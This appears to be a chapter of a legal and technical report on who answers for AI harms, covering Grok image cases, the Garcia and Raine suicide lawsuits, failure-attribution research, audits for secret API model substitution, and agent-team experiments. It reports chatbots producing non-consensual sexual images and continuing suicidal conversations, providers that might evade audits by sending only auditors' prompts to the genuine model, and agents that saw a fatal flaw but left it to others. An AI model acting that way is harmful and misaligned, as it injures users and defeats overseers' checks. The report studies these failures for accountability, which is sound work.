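Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that provides X in Europe, and not into xAI. Ofcom explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. When @grok posts an image on X, other users can see it, so X must assess the risk and take illegal images down. If somebody makes the same image in the separate Grok app, those duties generally don't apply unless the app searches the web for it or lets users share it. Ofcom said it therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal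 images in the app, although it was considering whether xAI had failed to keep children away from pornography.

The UK's Information Commissioner was able to investigate both X and xAI because data protection law covers the use of people's photographs in developing and running Grok. On 6 February it also became a crime in Britain to create such an image or ask for one, but a user's guilt does not clear either company.

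The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. Otherwise a company could keep a component out of its risk assessment by treating it as a separate service.

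The Amsterdam District Court (2026) took the most complete view of the system, ordering each company to change what it controlled. Offlimits, an organisation that fights online sexual abuse, had sued xAI and two X companies, and the court gave an interim judgment on 26 March. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, xAI had to stop generating and distributing sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, along with child abuse images. The X companies had to stop offering Grok on the platform for as long as it could produce such images. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) gives the penalty as €100,000 a day for each company, up to €10 million each.

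| Authority | Companies addressed | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X Internet Unlimited Company | Open, no findings as of 14 October 2026 |
| UK Information Commissioner | X and xAI | Investigation opened 3 February 2026 |
| European Commission | X | Unresolved in early December 2026 |
| Amsterdam District Court | xAI, X Corp and X Internet Unlimited Company | Interim orders of 26 March 2026 |

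In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, but X fixed this and the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok was still making sexualised images, even when users said the people in them had not consented. The EU has banned nudification apps, effective December 2026.

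Private lawsuits are testing both the claim that xAI made the images and the claim that its users did. In June 2026 Jess Asato, a British MP, was suing xAI, Grok's developer, in the High Court. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes her case as a test of whether a developer is liable for sexualised images that its users generate. A month later xAI sued a man in South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to make child abuse images. It was the company's first such case against a user, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). Winning it would not settle xAI's own liability, because a court can hold both responsible, the user for the request and the company for the system that carried it out.

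In November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns X. Dobler (2026) reports in *Virginia und Oregon verklagen SpaceX* that the states object to misleading promises about safety as well as the images. xAI can argue that users are to blame for the images, but users did not write the promises.

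## Two lawsuits over deaths: the model supplier and the filter that only flagged

Two American families have sued AI companies after their teenage sons, who had confided in chatbots, died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in Florida, a mother sued the company that ran the chatbot and Google, which she said had supplied technology for it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, in California, the parents allege that OpenAI's safety filter flagged hundreds of messages while its model continued the conversation. Most of these details come from the families' complaints, and the companies deny responsibility.

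### Character.AI, its founders and Google

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and he mostly talked to ones from *Game of Thrones*. His parents saw him become withdrawn and took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and suspected social media. Sewell died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

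The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, an American judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) therefore gives Garcia's version of events.

Shazeer and De Freitas were Google engineers who developed LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. The two engineers left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023 the company began using Google's cloud computers, and Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.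 In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model. Google also rehired both founders and hired several key employees.

Character Technologies controlled the app and the model. Users could write their own characters, but Garcia says these relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. She alleges that the founders personally wrote much of the model's code and directed the company. Google supplied the computing power, and Garcia believes Google also invented the underlying model and built the first version.

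Google rejects this account, and its spokesperson said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it", according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the relationship complex because Google first let the technology go and then brought it partly back. The $2.7 billion deal, the most conspicuous tie between the companies, came five months after Sewell's death, so it can't have affected the answers he received. The claim that Google supplied part of the app has to rest on what Google did before the deal.

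### When the maker of a part answers for the whole product

Under Florida law, a company that makes a defective part is liable if the defect causes harm. The maker of a part that isn't defective can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

This rule could apply to failures like the one in the pharmacy example, where every component worked but the combination was dangerous. The company that licensed the leaflets would not be liable merely for supplying accurate text. It might be liable if its engineers had helped design the search that returned a leaflet without checking the syrup's strength.

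Google argued that none of its own parts were in Character.AI and that it had not helped integrate any. Judge Anne Conway accepted that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. She cited an earlier case in which the company that wrote a drug label had not supplied a part to the generic drug makers who chose to copy it. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and Conway held that this allegation was enough at such an early stage.

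Conway relied on the cloud agreement for the question of integration. Garcia alleged that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's processors, and Conway thought this level of involvement supported the claim that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. She contrasted this with a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but had not taken a substantial part in integrating them into the car.

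The alleged defect was that the characters seemed human. They stuttered, showed the dots that normally mean someone is typing, and often insisted they were real people. Garcia says this led Sewell to read too much into their words, the risk Google's employees had described.

Conway's reasoning on integration is the weakest part of this analysis. Processors let a model run, but they don't make a character pretend to be a person, and the seat maker arguably had more influence over the car. If hosting a model were enough, cloud companies could be liable for thousands of products they know little about. Garcia's allegation that Google had tailored its services to the start-up's needs, which Conway noted elsewhere in the order, is better support for integration. At a trial, Garcia would have needed evidence of what Google's engineers did for the app.

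Even so, Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman called it "historic" that a supplier of digital infrastructure could be liable as a maker of component parts, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes a rule on makers of defective components, whereas Garcia had to persuade a judge to apply case law about physical goods.

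### The ruling of May 2025

Conway signed the order on 20 May 2025. She dismissed one of Garcia's claims and let the others continue.

| Claim or defence | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Google is liable as a component maker | Continues |
| Google aided and abetted Character Technologies | Continues |
| The app was a defective product | Continues for defects in the app, but not for ideas or expressions within it |
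| Negligence | Continues, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children | Continues, because both sides had argued the point too thinly |
| Failure to warn | Continues, because Garcia says she would have stopped Sewell using the app if she had known the dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Continues, because characters insisted they were real people |
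| Unjust enrichment from subscription fees and personal data | Continues, including against Google if it received Sewell's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress on Garcia | Dismissed, because the conduct was not outrageous enough in law and was not directed at her |
| The chatbot's output is protected speech | Not accepted at this stage |
| The court has no jurisdiction over the founders | Rejected for now, but the founders could raise it again after 90 days |

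The ruling on whether the app is a product affects most other chatbots. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and they have rejected product claims over what video games expressed. Conway therefore separated the characters' remarks about sex and suicide from the app's design. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway drew on a 2022 Florida decision that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, in a case where the claimant said its design had distracted a driver.

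This distinction works well for a missing age check but less well for a character's stutter, which is a design choice that reaches the user as words. A company could argue that any claim about a chatbot's manner is a claim about what it said.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the characters' words. Conway let them rely on their users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she found that they had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. They compared the characters to video game characters without showing how they were alike. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 Supreme Court case whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision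 to an AI tool. The Munich court later raised a similar doubt about AI Overviews.

Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that chatbot output was speech at that point, so the defendants could have tried again with a better argument.

To sue Google for aiding and abetting Character Technologies, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Conway thought that Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew. She distinguished Google's alleged help from Twitter's conduct in a 2023 case that the Supreme Court decided in Twitter's favour. Twitter had offered its ordinary services to everyone, including terrorists, while Google allegedly provided specialised services to a company it knew well.

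In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers' mental health. As AI Productivity notes, a settlement sets no precedent. This one leaves open whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, whether a court would ultimately have treated its output as speech, and whether Google supplied a component at all. Lawyers can still cite Conway's order, but only to show that such allegations are enough to start a case.

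### The flagged messages in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first mainly for schoolwork. He later told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and he died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in Adam's conversations for signs of danger. The system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The complaint says that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16. Fortune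 (2025) reported that, according to the original complaint, the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems tracked all this "in real-time", but they don't explain where they got the scores. OpenAI also makes its moderation classifier available to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run the saved messages through it after Adam's death. In that case, the scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not what OpenAI had recorded while Adam was alive. OpenAI's logs could show whether its systems recorded the scores at the time.

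The complaint also quotes OpenAI's claim that the classifier detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. High accuracy can mean very little when few messages concern self-harm. If two in 1,000 did, a filter that never flagged anything would also be right 99.8% of the time.

### How a filter can detect a danger and change nothing

A safety filter's score has no effect unless other software has a rule that triggers an action when the score is above the threshold. The software could block the reply, add a crisis line, give the model new instructions, pass the message to a different model or alert an employee. If nobody writes that rule, the system stores the score and the model answers as it would have without the filter.

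With Claude Fable 5, a flag led to a refusal or an answer from another model. The Raines allege that OpenAI had nothing comparable for conversations about suicide.

The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have connected its filter to a block because ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted books and to make certain images. The image refusals are stronger evidence because the lawyers attribute them to the moderation system. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI had already connected that system to a block for one kind of request. The refusals to reproduce books may come from the model's training, with no separate filter involved, and the complaint quotes OpenAI describing how it trains models to refuse.

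A company can have good reasons not to block every flagged message. Novelists, students and people who have recovered from a crisis all write about suicide, and someone in danger may take a refusal as a rejection. The threshold also matters. By the lawyers' figures, a rule that acted at 90% confidence would have triggered 23 times, and one that acted at 50% would have triggered 181 times. These are reasons to choose the action carefully, but they don't explain why even the 23 most confident flags would have had no effect.

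The model's instructions made a working connection to the moderation system more important. The complaint alleges that until May 2024 OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests involving self-harm. OpenAI then allegedly told it to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation", while also not encouraging self-harm. Keeping a distressed person talking may well be better than turning them away, but another component then has to detect when the conversation itself becomes dangerous, and the moderation system was the obvious choice.

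Blocking individual messages would still not have been enough. According to the lawyers, the last photograph Adam sent scored 0% for self-harm, although it came after months of warning signs. A filter that scored each message separately would have let it through, even if OpenAI had set it to block flagged messages. A rule that counted earlier flags could have worked better. For example, a rule requiring human review after ten flagged messages in one week would have triggered by April.

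The model may also have become less reliable as the conversations grew longer. In a post published the day the Raines sued, and quoted in the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long exchanges. ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer that OpenAI's safeguards should have prevented. The lawyers say that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-question tests but only 73.5% in a later test with several turns. The tests may have differed in other ways, so length alone may not explain the drop. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifier sometimes "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

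### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) also quotes OpenAI's statement that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI said that the chats in the complaint needed more context, and it gave the court that context under seal.

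The referrals and the flags could both be real. Even if every referral had followed a flagged message, most flagged messages would probably still have received no referral. OpenAI's own description of long conversations is also consistent with a chatbot recommending help many times and later giving a dangerous answer. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter more to the question of cause, because OpenAI can argue that he might have died without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could still have made things worse, although he was already vulnerable.

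OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company argued that these terms restrict use by people under 18, prohibit content about suicide and self-harm, and state that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". By this argument, Adam had misused the product. X similarly blamed users who asked Grok for illegal images, but unlike Adam, who died, those users were harming other people.

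The age restriction is a weaker defence if OpenAI's memory feature had stored Adam's age, as his parents allege, because the company's own system then had the information that should have triggered the restriction. Terms of use are also a doubtful defence when the user is a minor. In *Garcia*, Sewell's mother disowned any contract he had made as a child, and Conway let her claim for unjust enrichment continue partly because the parties disputed whether a contract existed.

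*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's other defence was Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's content. OpenAI had not relied on it in *Walters*. Google can point to the web pages that an AI Overview summarises, but it is harder to name anyone other than OpenAI who supplied ChatGPT's replies in a private conversation about a user's feelings.

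The Raines' lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing. He told CNBC that OpenAI and its lawyers "abjectly ignore all of the damning facts" in the complaint, Stocktwits reports.

### The case in late 2026

*Raine* is now coordinated with other lawsuits against OpenAI, according to the court's *Order Re* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate the 12 cases so that one judge could handle them together. He paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

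By 1 December, 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newest came from a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026. OpenAI and the families were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, the stricter standards of product liability law would not apply, and the families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

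Conway's order does not bind a California court, but her distinction between design and expression would help the Raines. Their complaint about an unconnected filter concerns design, because it does not depend on any particular sentence being defective. Their complaints about what ChatGPT told Adam are more vulnerable to the argument that words are not products.

### Knowledge and the power to act

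In *Garcia*, how the companies divided the work affected whether anyone could pay damages. Garcia alleged that the 2024 deal with Google had left Character Technologies as "a shell of a company". If so, winning against Character Technologies alone might have brought her little money, and she needed to show that Google had done more than sell computing power.

OpenAI ran both the filter and the model in *Raine*, so it can't pass the blame to another firm, but the division between them still matters to what OpenAI knew. In Conway's banking examples, unusual activity on an account does not by itself mean that the bank actually knows about a fraud, but the bank may know if its own investigator has looked into the account. A filter score that no employee reads seems closer to the unusual activity than to the investigation. However, the Raines may not need to prove actual knowledge, since they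 are suing for negligence and defective design. A jury could ask whether a careful company would have used the scores.

Treating flags as evidence against a company could give companies an incentive not to scan conversations, because a company that never scanned would have no flags to explain. The defective design claim reduces this incentive. A chatbot with no filter for suicidal messages is no safer than one whose filter flags them but triggers no action, so a family could argue that the missing filter is itself the defect.

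The two cases also differ in how easily Google and OpenAI could have made the products safer. Google did not run Character.AI's app, so it could not have added an age check on its own, although it could have threatened to stop supplying computing power. OpenAI could have made its filter trigger a response without another company's agreement. About a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive conversations to a different model.

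## Experiments on tracing a bad answer to one component

NEDA and Cass needed to know which component had failed, as does any operator that wants to recover money from a vendor or stop an error from happening again. The German courts that ruled against Aesthetify, Google and xAI did not need to know, because in each case one company was responsible for every component. Researchers have mostly studied fault tracing on systems of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser. These systems keep a log of which agent did what.

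### The Who&When experiment

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents with different jobs worked on one question. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people built the other. The dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures.

Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the "decisive" step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The correction leaves earlier steps unchanged, and later steps are adjusted to follow from it. The experts spent about 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. If an agent had looked something up, the experts had to visit the website to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

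Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the component at fault. In the first, GPT-4o read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it repeatedly halved the log, each time keeping the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table gives its accuracy when it also had the correct answer to the original question.

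| Method | Right agent, generated systems | Right step, generated systems | Right agent, hand-built system | Right step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Whole log at once | 54% | 13% | 55% | 5% |
| One step at a time | 35% | 26% | 34% | 7% |
| Repeated halving | 44% | 24% | 52% | 7% |

Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent at fault, but on the generated systems it found the right step less often than guessing would. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

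The methods did better in aggregate. On the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That could help an operator decide what to repair first, but it would not help a vendor blamed for a particular answer.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models are much better at this. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 whole logs from the generated systems, but not the correct answers. It found the right step in 46% of the logs, compared with 14% for GPT-4o under the same condition. Accuracy rose to 55% when one agent first mapped which steps relied on which and another used the map to search the log. On the hand-built system, this method's accuracy was only 29%.

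*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result across all 184 failures. Its program, which also traces how an error spreads from step to step, found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%.

Failures are still hard to trace in long logs. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, tested their method on 1,140 failure logs that averaged 156 steps. It found the exact step that caused the failure in 23.6% of them and came within five steps in 36%. They used fairly light models, so stronger models might do better.

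Scores are higher on a later dataset, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed, so the source of each failure is known. On 300 of these failures, Deng and colleagues found the right step 80.3% of the time. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that cues in the dataset let a simple predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps. The scoring is also more lenient because it accepts any of several answers for some failures.

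Where people supplied the labels, an answer marked wrong may be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have tackled the task. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two annotators gave exactly the same answer on 15 of 30 failures. A program that matches a human label about half the time may do roughly as well as a second person would, although these studies used different sets of failures.

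Which component is at fault also depends on the rule for assigning blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 220 failures built with a different rule from Zhang's. Suppose an agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it. Under Chen's rule, the checker is at fault, because the system could still have recovered until then. Zhang's rule would place the fault with the agent that invented the fact, provided that correcting it would have saved the run. Both rules combine a finding about cause with a judgment about who should have prevented the failure, which a judge or anyone drafting a contract also has to make.

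### Bad source, bad selection or bad summary

An answer based on a web search can go wrong in three places. The source may be false, the retrieval component may select the wrong page, or the model may misstate what the page says. An investigator can separate these by replaying the answer with one part changed and everything else left as it was:

1. Correct the false passage in the source. If the answer is now right, the source was at fault.
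2. Give the model a better page than the one retrieval selected. If that fixes the answer, and the better page was available to the search, selection was at fault.
3. Keep the page and replace the model's reading of it with an accurate one. If that fixes the answer, the summary was at fault.

The condition in step 2 matters because a better page would also correct an error caused by a false source. Retrieval is at fault only if it could have found that page.

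Deng and colleagues describe a failure from Who&When in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, the agent WebSurfer retrieved a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent, Assistant, put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the system answered five, but the correct count was six. The source was accurate and WebSurfer had selected the right page, so changing either would not have helped. Correcting Assistant's summary of the ranking at step 16 changes the count to six, so the failure is traced to that summary.

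Deng's program reached that conclusion by reading the log, without rerunning anything. That is safe enough when anyone can count the films. For harder cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log cannot distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. If a company rewrites its system prompt on Monday and complaints begin on Tuesday, the prompt seems the obvious cause, but the model supplier may have updated the model the same night. The system for improving customer-service agents described in *CARE* (2026) therefore reruns failures where feasible and varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately.

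One rerun proves little, because a model may answer differently each time. Suppose the original set-up gives a wrong answer in 40 of 100 reruns, and replacing the retrieved page with a better one reduces this to 10. If the better page never spoils a good answer, retrieval was responsible for about three in four of the wrong answers. Nobody can say for certain whether it was responsible for the wrong answer a particular customer received.

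Restoring the original conditions can also be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test system at 24 points and restarted it from each one. The system's tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. Five restarted copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points with the 5% failure rate and at 20 points with the 20% rate. The saved state had left out the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers restored this too, every copy matched the original.

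No language model took part in that test, and the differences never changed the final grade, so it doesn't show how often real investigations go wrong in this way. But a company that compares its replays only with each other could be confident in a wrong conclusion. Some runs can't be replayed at all. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* rebuilt 70 of 94. A customer of a hosted model may also find that the supplier has changed or withdrawn the version that gave the answer.

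### Two faults that need each other

Replay can also give a clear result without settling who is responsible. Suppose an airline changes its refund rule and keeps the old page online, clearly marked with its expiry date. When a customer asks the airline's chatbot about refunds, one company's search component returns both pages, with the old one first. Another company's model uses whichever page comes first, regardless of date, so the customer gets the old rule.

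| Order of the pages | How the model uses them | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old page first | Takes the first page | Wrong |
| New page first | Takes the first page | Right |
| Old page first | Checks the dates | Right |
| New page first | Checks the dates | Right |

The model supplier can rerun the question with the pages in the right order and show that the error disappears. The search company can do the same with a model that checks dates. Both tests are fair, and each seems to prove that the other company caused the error. If each company is fully responsible for an error that correcting its component would have prevented, their shares of the responsibility add up to 200%.

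Zhang's rule would select the search component because it acted first. Chen's would select the model if checking dates was part of its job. Responsibility could also go to the company that could have fixed its part more cheaply, or the loss could be divided equally. These methods all allocate responsibility after the replay is complete. *CARE* doesn't force a choice, because it has a label for failures with several causes or an unknown cause. In this example, the airline has the weakest excuse, since it chose to combine the two parts and could have tested them with this question.

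The opposite can happen when either fault is enough by itself to produce the wrong answer. If the system prompt also stated the old refund rule, correcting only the search order or only the prompt might leave the answer wrong. Each party could then show that fixing its own mistake would have made no difference.

### Testing whether an API runs the model it names

An investigator who replays an answer has to know which model wrote it. A company that sells API access to a model could save money by secretly using a smaller model, or a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways for a customer to detect such a substitution.

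When asked to identify itself, the model could usually give its family name at most, and a system prompt could make it give a different one. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style also failed, distinguishing compressed copies from the originals about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

A statistical test was more promising. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose that two answers from the API match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the genuine copy, but an answer from the API and one from the copy match at only 9. The test measures the distance between the two sets as

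12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

If both sets came from the same model, the distance should be near zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and measures the distance again, repeating this 1,000 times. If only 10 of these random splits give a distance of 6 or more, a result that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and the auditor can conclude that the API is doing something different.

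*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that companies choose their own settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and often add a standard system prompt. These choices can be honest, but they also change the answers, so an auditor who compares an API with a single reference copy can mistake them for a model substitution.

The test can also miss a real substitution. Cai and colleagues found that, with smaller models, it detected a compressed copy less than 20% of the time, even when the copy wrote every answer. It worked better on larger models, but was less effective when the copy wrote only a fifth of the answers. A dishonest company could recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) and *API-TAIL* both present tests for detecting companies that substitute models only some of the time.

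All these comparisons need a genuine copy of the model that the auditor can run or otherwise trust. The makers of models such as GPT-6 and Claude don't publish them, so outsiders have no independent copy. Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, but not every company reveals these. They also discuss secure hardware that could prove which model it is running, but providers would have to adopt it.

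Even a successful audit only describes a pattern across many answers. If it shows that a substitute model writes 20% of them, a customer with one bad answer knows only that there was a one-in-five chance of getting the substitute, unless something else about the answer shows which model wrote it. The server log in the Codex case was much better evidence because it recorded which model produced a single response.

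### Teams of AI agents that leave the checking to others

Tracing is a search for something a component did wrong, but sometimes an answer is bad because no component ran a necessary check. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams and found a kind of diffusion of responsibility in the teams.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, a missed case was fatal, treatment cost $4,000, and sending a patient home cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least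 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 or more.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task either to one agent or to a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

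Another model then read the logs and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the problem but did nothing about it, or wrote that another agent should fix it or that it didn't need fixing. Across the five models, differences in these three steps statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. This is only an estimate of how much of the gap they caused, because the researchers assigned agents to teams at random but could not randomly assign which agents would test the program.

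The agents were more like the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed than the students who overheard a seizure. The manager had given each coder a narrow job. Keeping to that job can be a sensible way to follow instructions, and changing other agents' code without permission has risks too.

Having coders review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the instructions asked them to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close it either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, helped more. Averaged over the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points. A written safety specification from the manager alone added 15 points, and the two measures together added 32. The specification hardly changed how often the agents tested, so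 it probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

The safety lead resembles the overseer that Thompson proposed for governments, because it knew that safety was its job and had the power to act on it.

The result was weaker on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles. False articles attracted more views, so popularity conflicted with accuracy. Teams again did worse on average, although the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points. Naming a safety lead made little difference by itself, but combined with the specification it recovered about 8 of the 12 points that teams lost on average. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the gap, so something other than diffusion of responsibility must explain most of it. The experiments used only Anthropic's models.

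An investigator would have trouble tracing the sepsis failures to one component. Each of the eight parts might have done what the manager asked, and the log would have no entry for the test that nobody ran. To find the omission, the investigator would need to know who was supposed to run the test, but the team had no safety lead and had never decided that.

### What to log, and who has the logs

Chen and colleagues measured how much tracing a failure depends on the quality of the log. With complete logs, their best log-reading method found the right agent in 66% of failures and the right step in 30%. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Being able to rerun the system raised the figure for steps only to 33%. They also estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably traced, because its logs contain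 only the agents' outputs.

Their list of what to record includes the task, the design of the system, each agent's instructions and tools, everything it received and produced at each step, and what each tool returned. A replay also needs the exact model version, its settings and, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found, any random numbers that affected the run. For the pharmacy's chat assistant, these records would probably be in several places:

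| Record | Likely holder |
|---|---|
| What the parent typed and saw | The pharmacy or the app's builder |
| The system prompt in force that day | The pharmacy or the app's builder |
| The router's choice and the model version | Whoever runs the router, and the model supplier |
| The leaflets retrieved, as they read at the time | The firm that runs the search index |
| The model's complete input, output and settings | The app's builder and the model supplier |
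| The filter's score, its threshold and any action | Whoever runs the filter |

The parent holds none of these records, except perhaps a screenshot like Moffatt's. The pharmacy may hold only the first two. Unless the companies attach a shared identifier to each request, they may be unable to match their records. A company whose log shows its own mistake has little reason to share it unless a contract or court order requires it to. It may also have good reasons to refuse, since the logs contain customers' medical questions.

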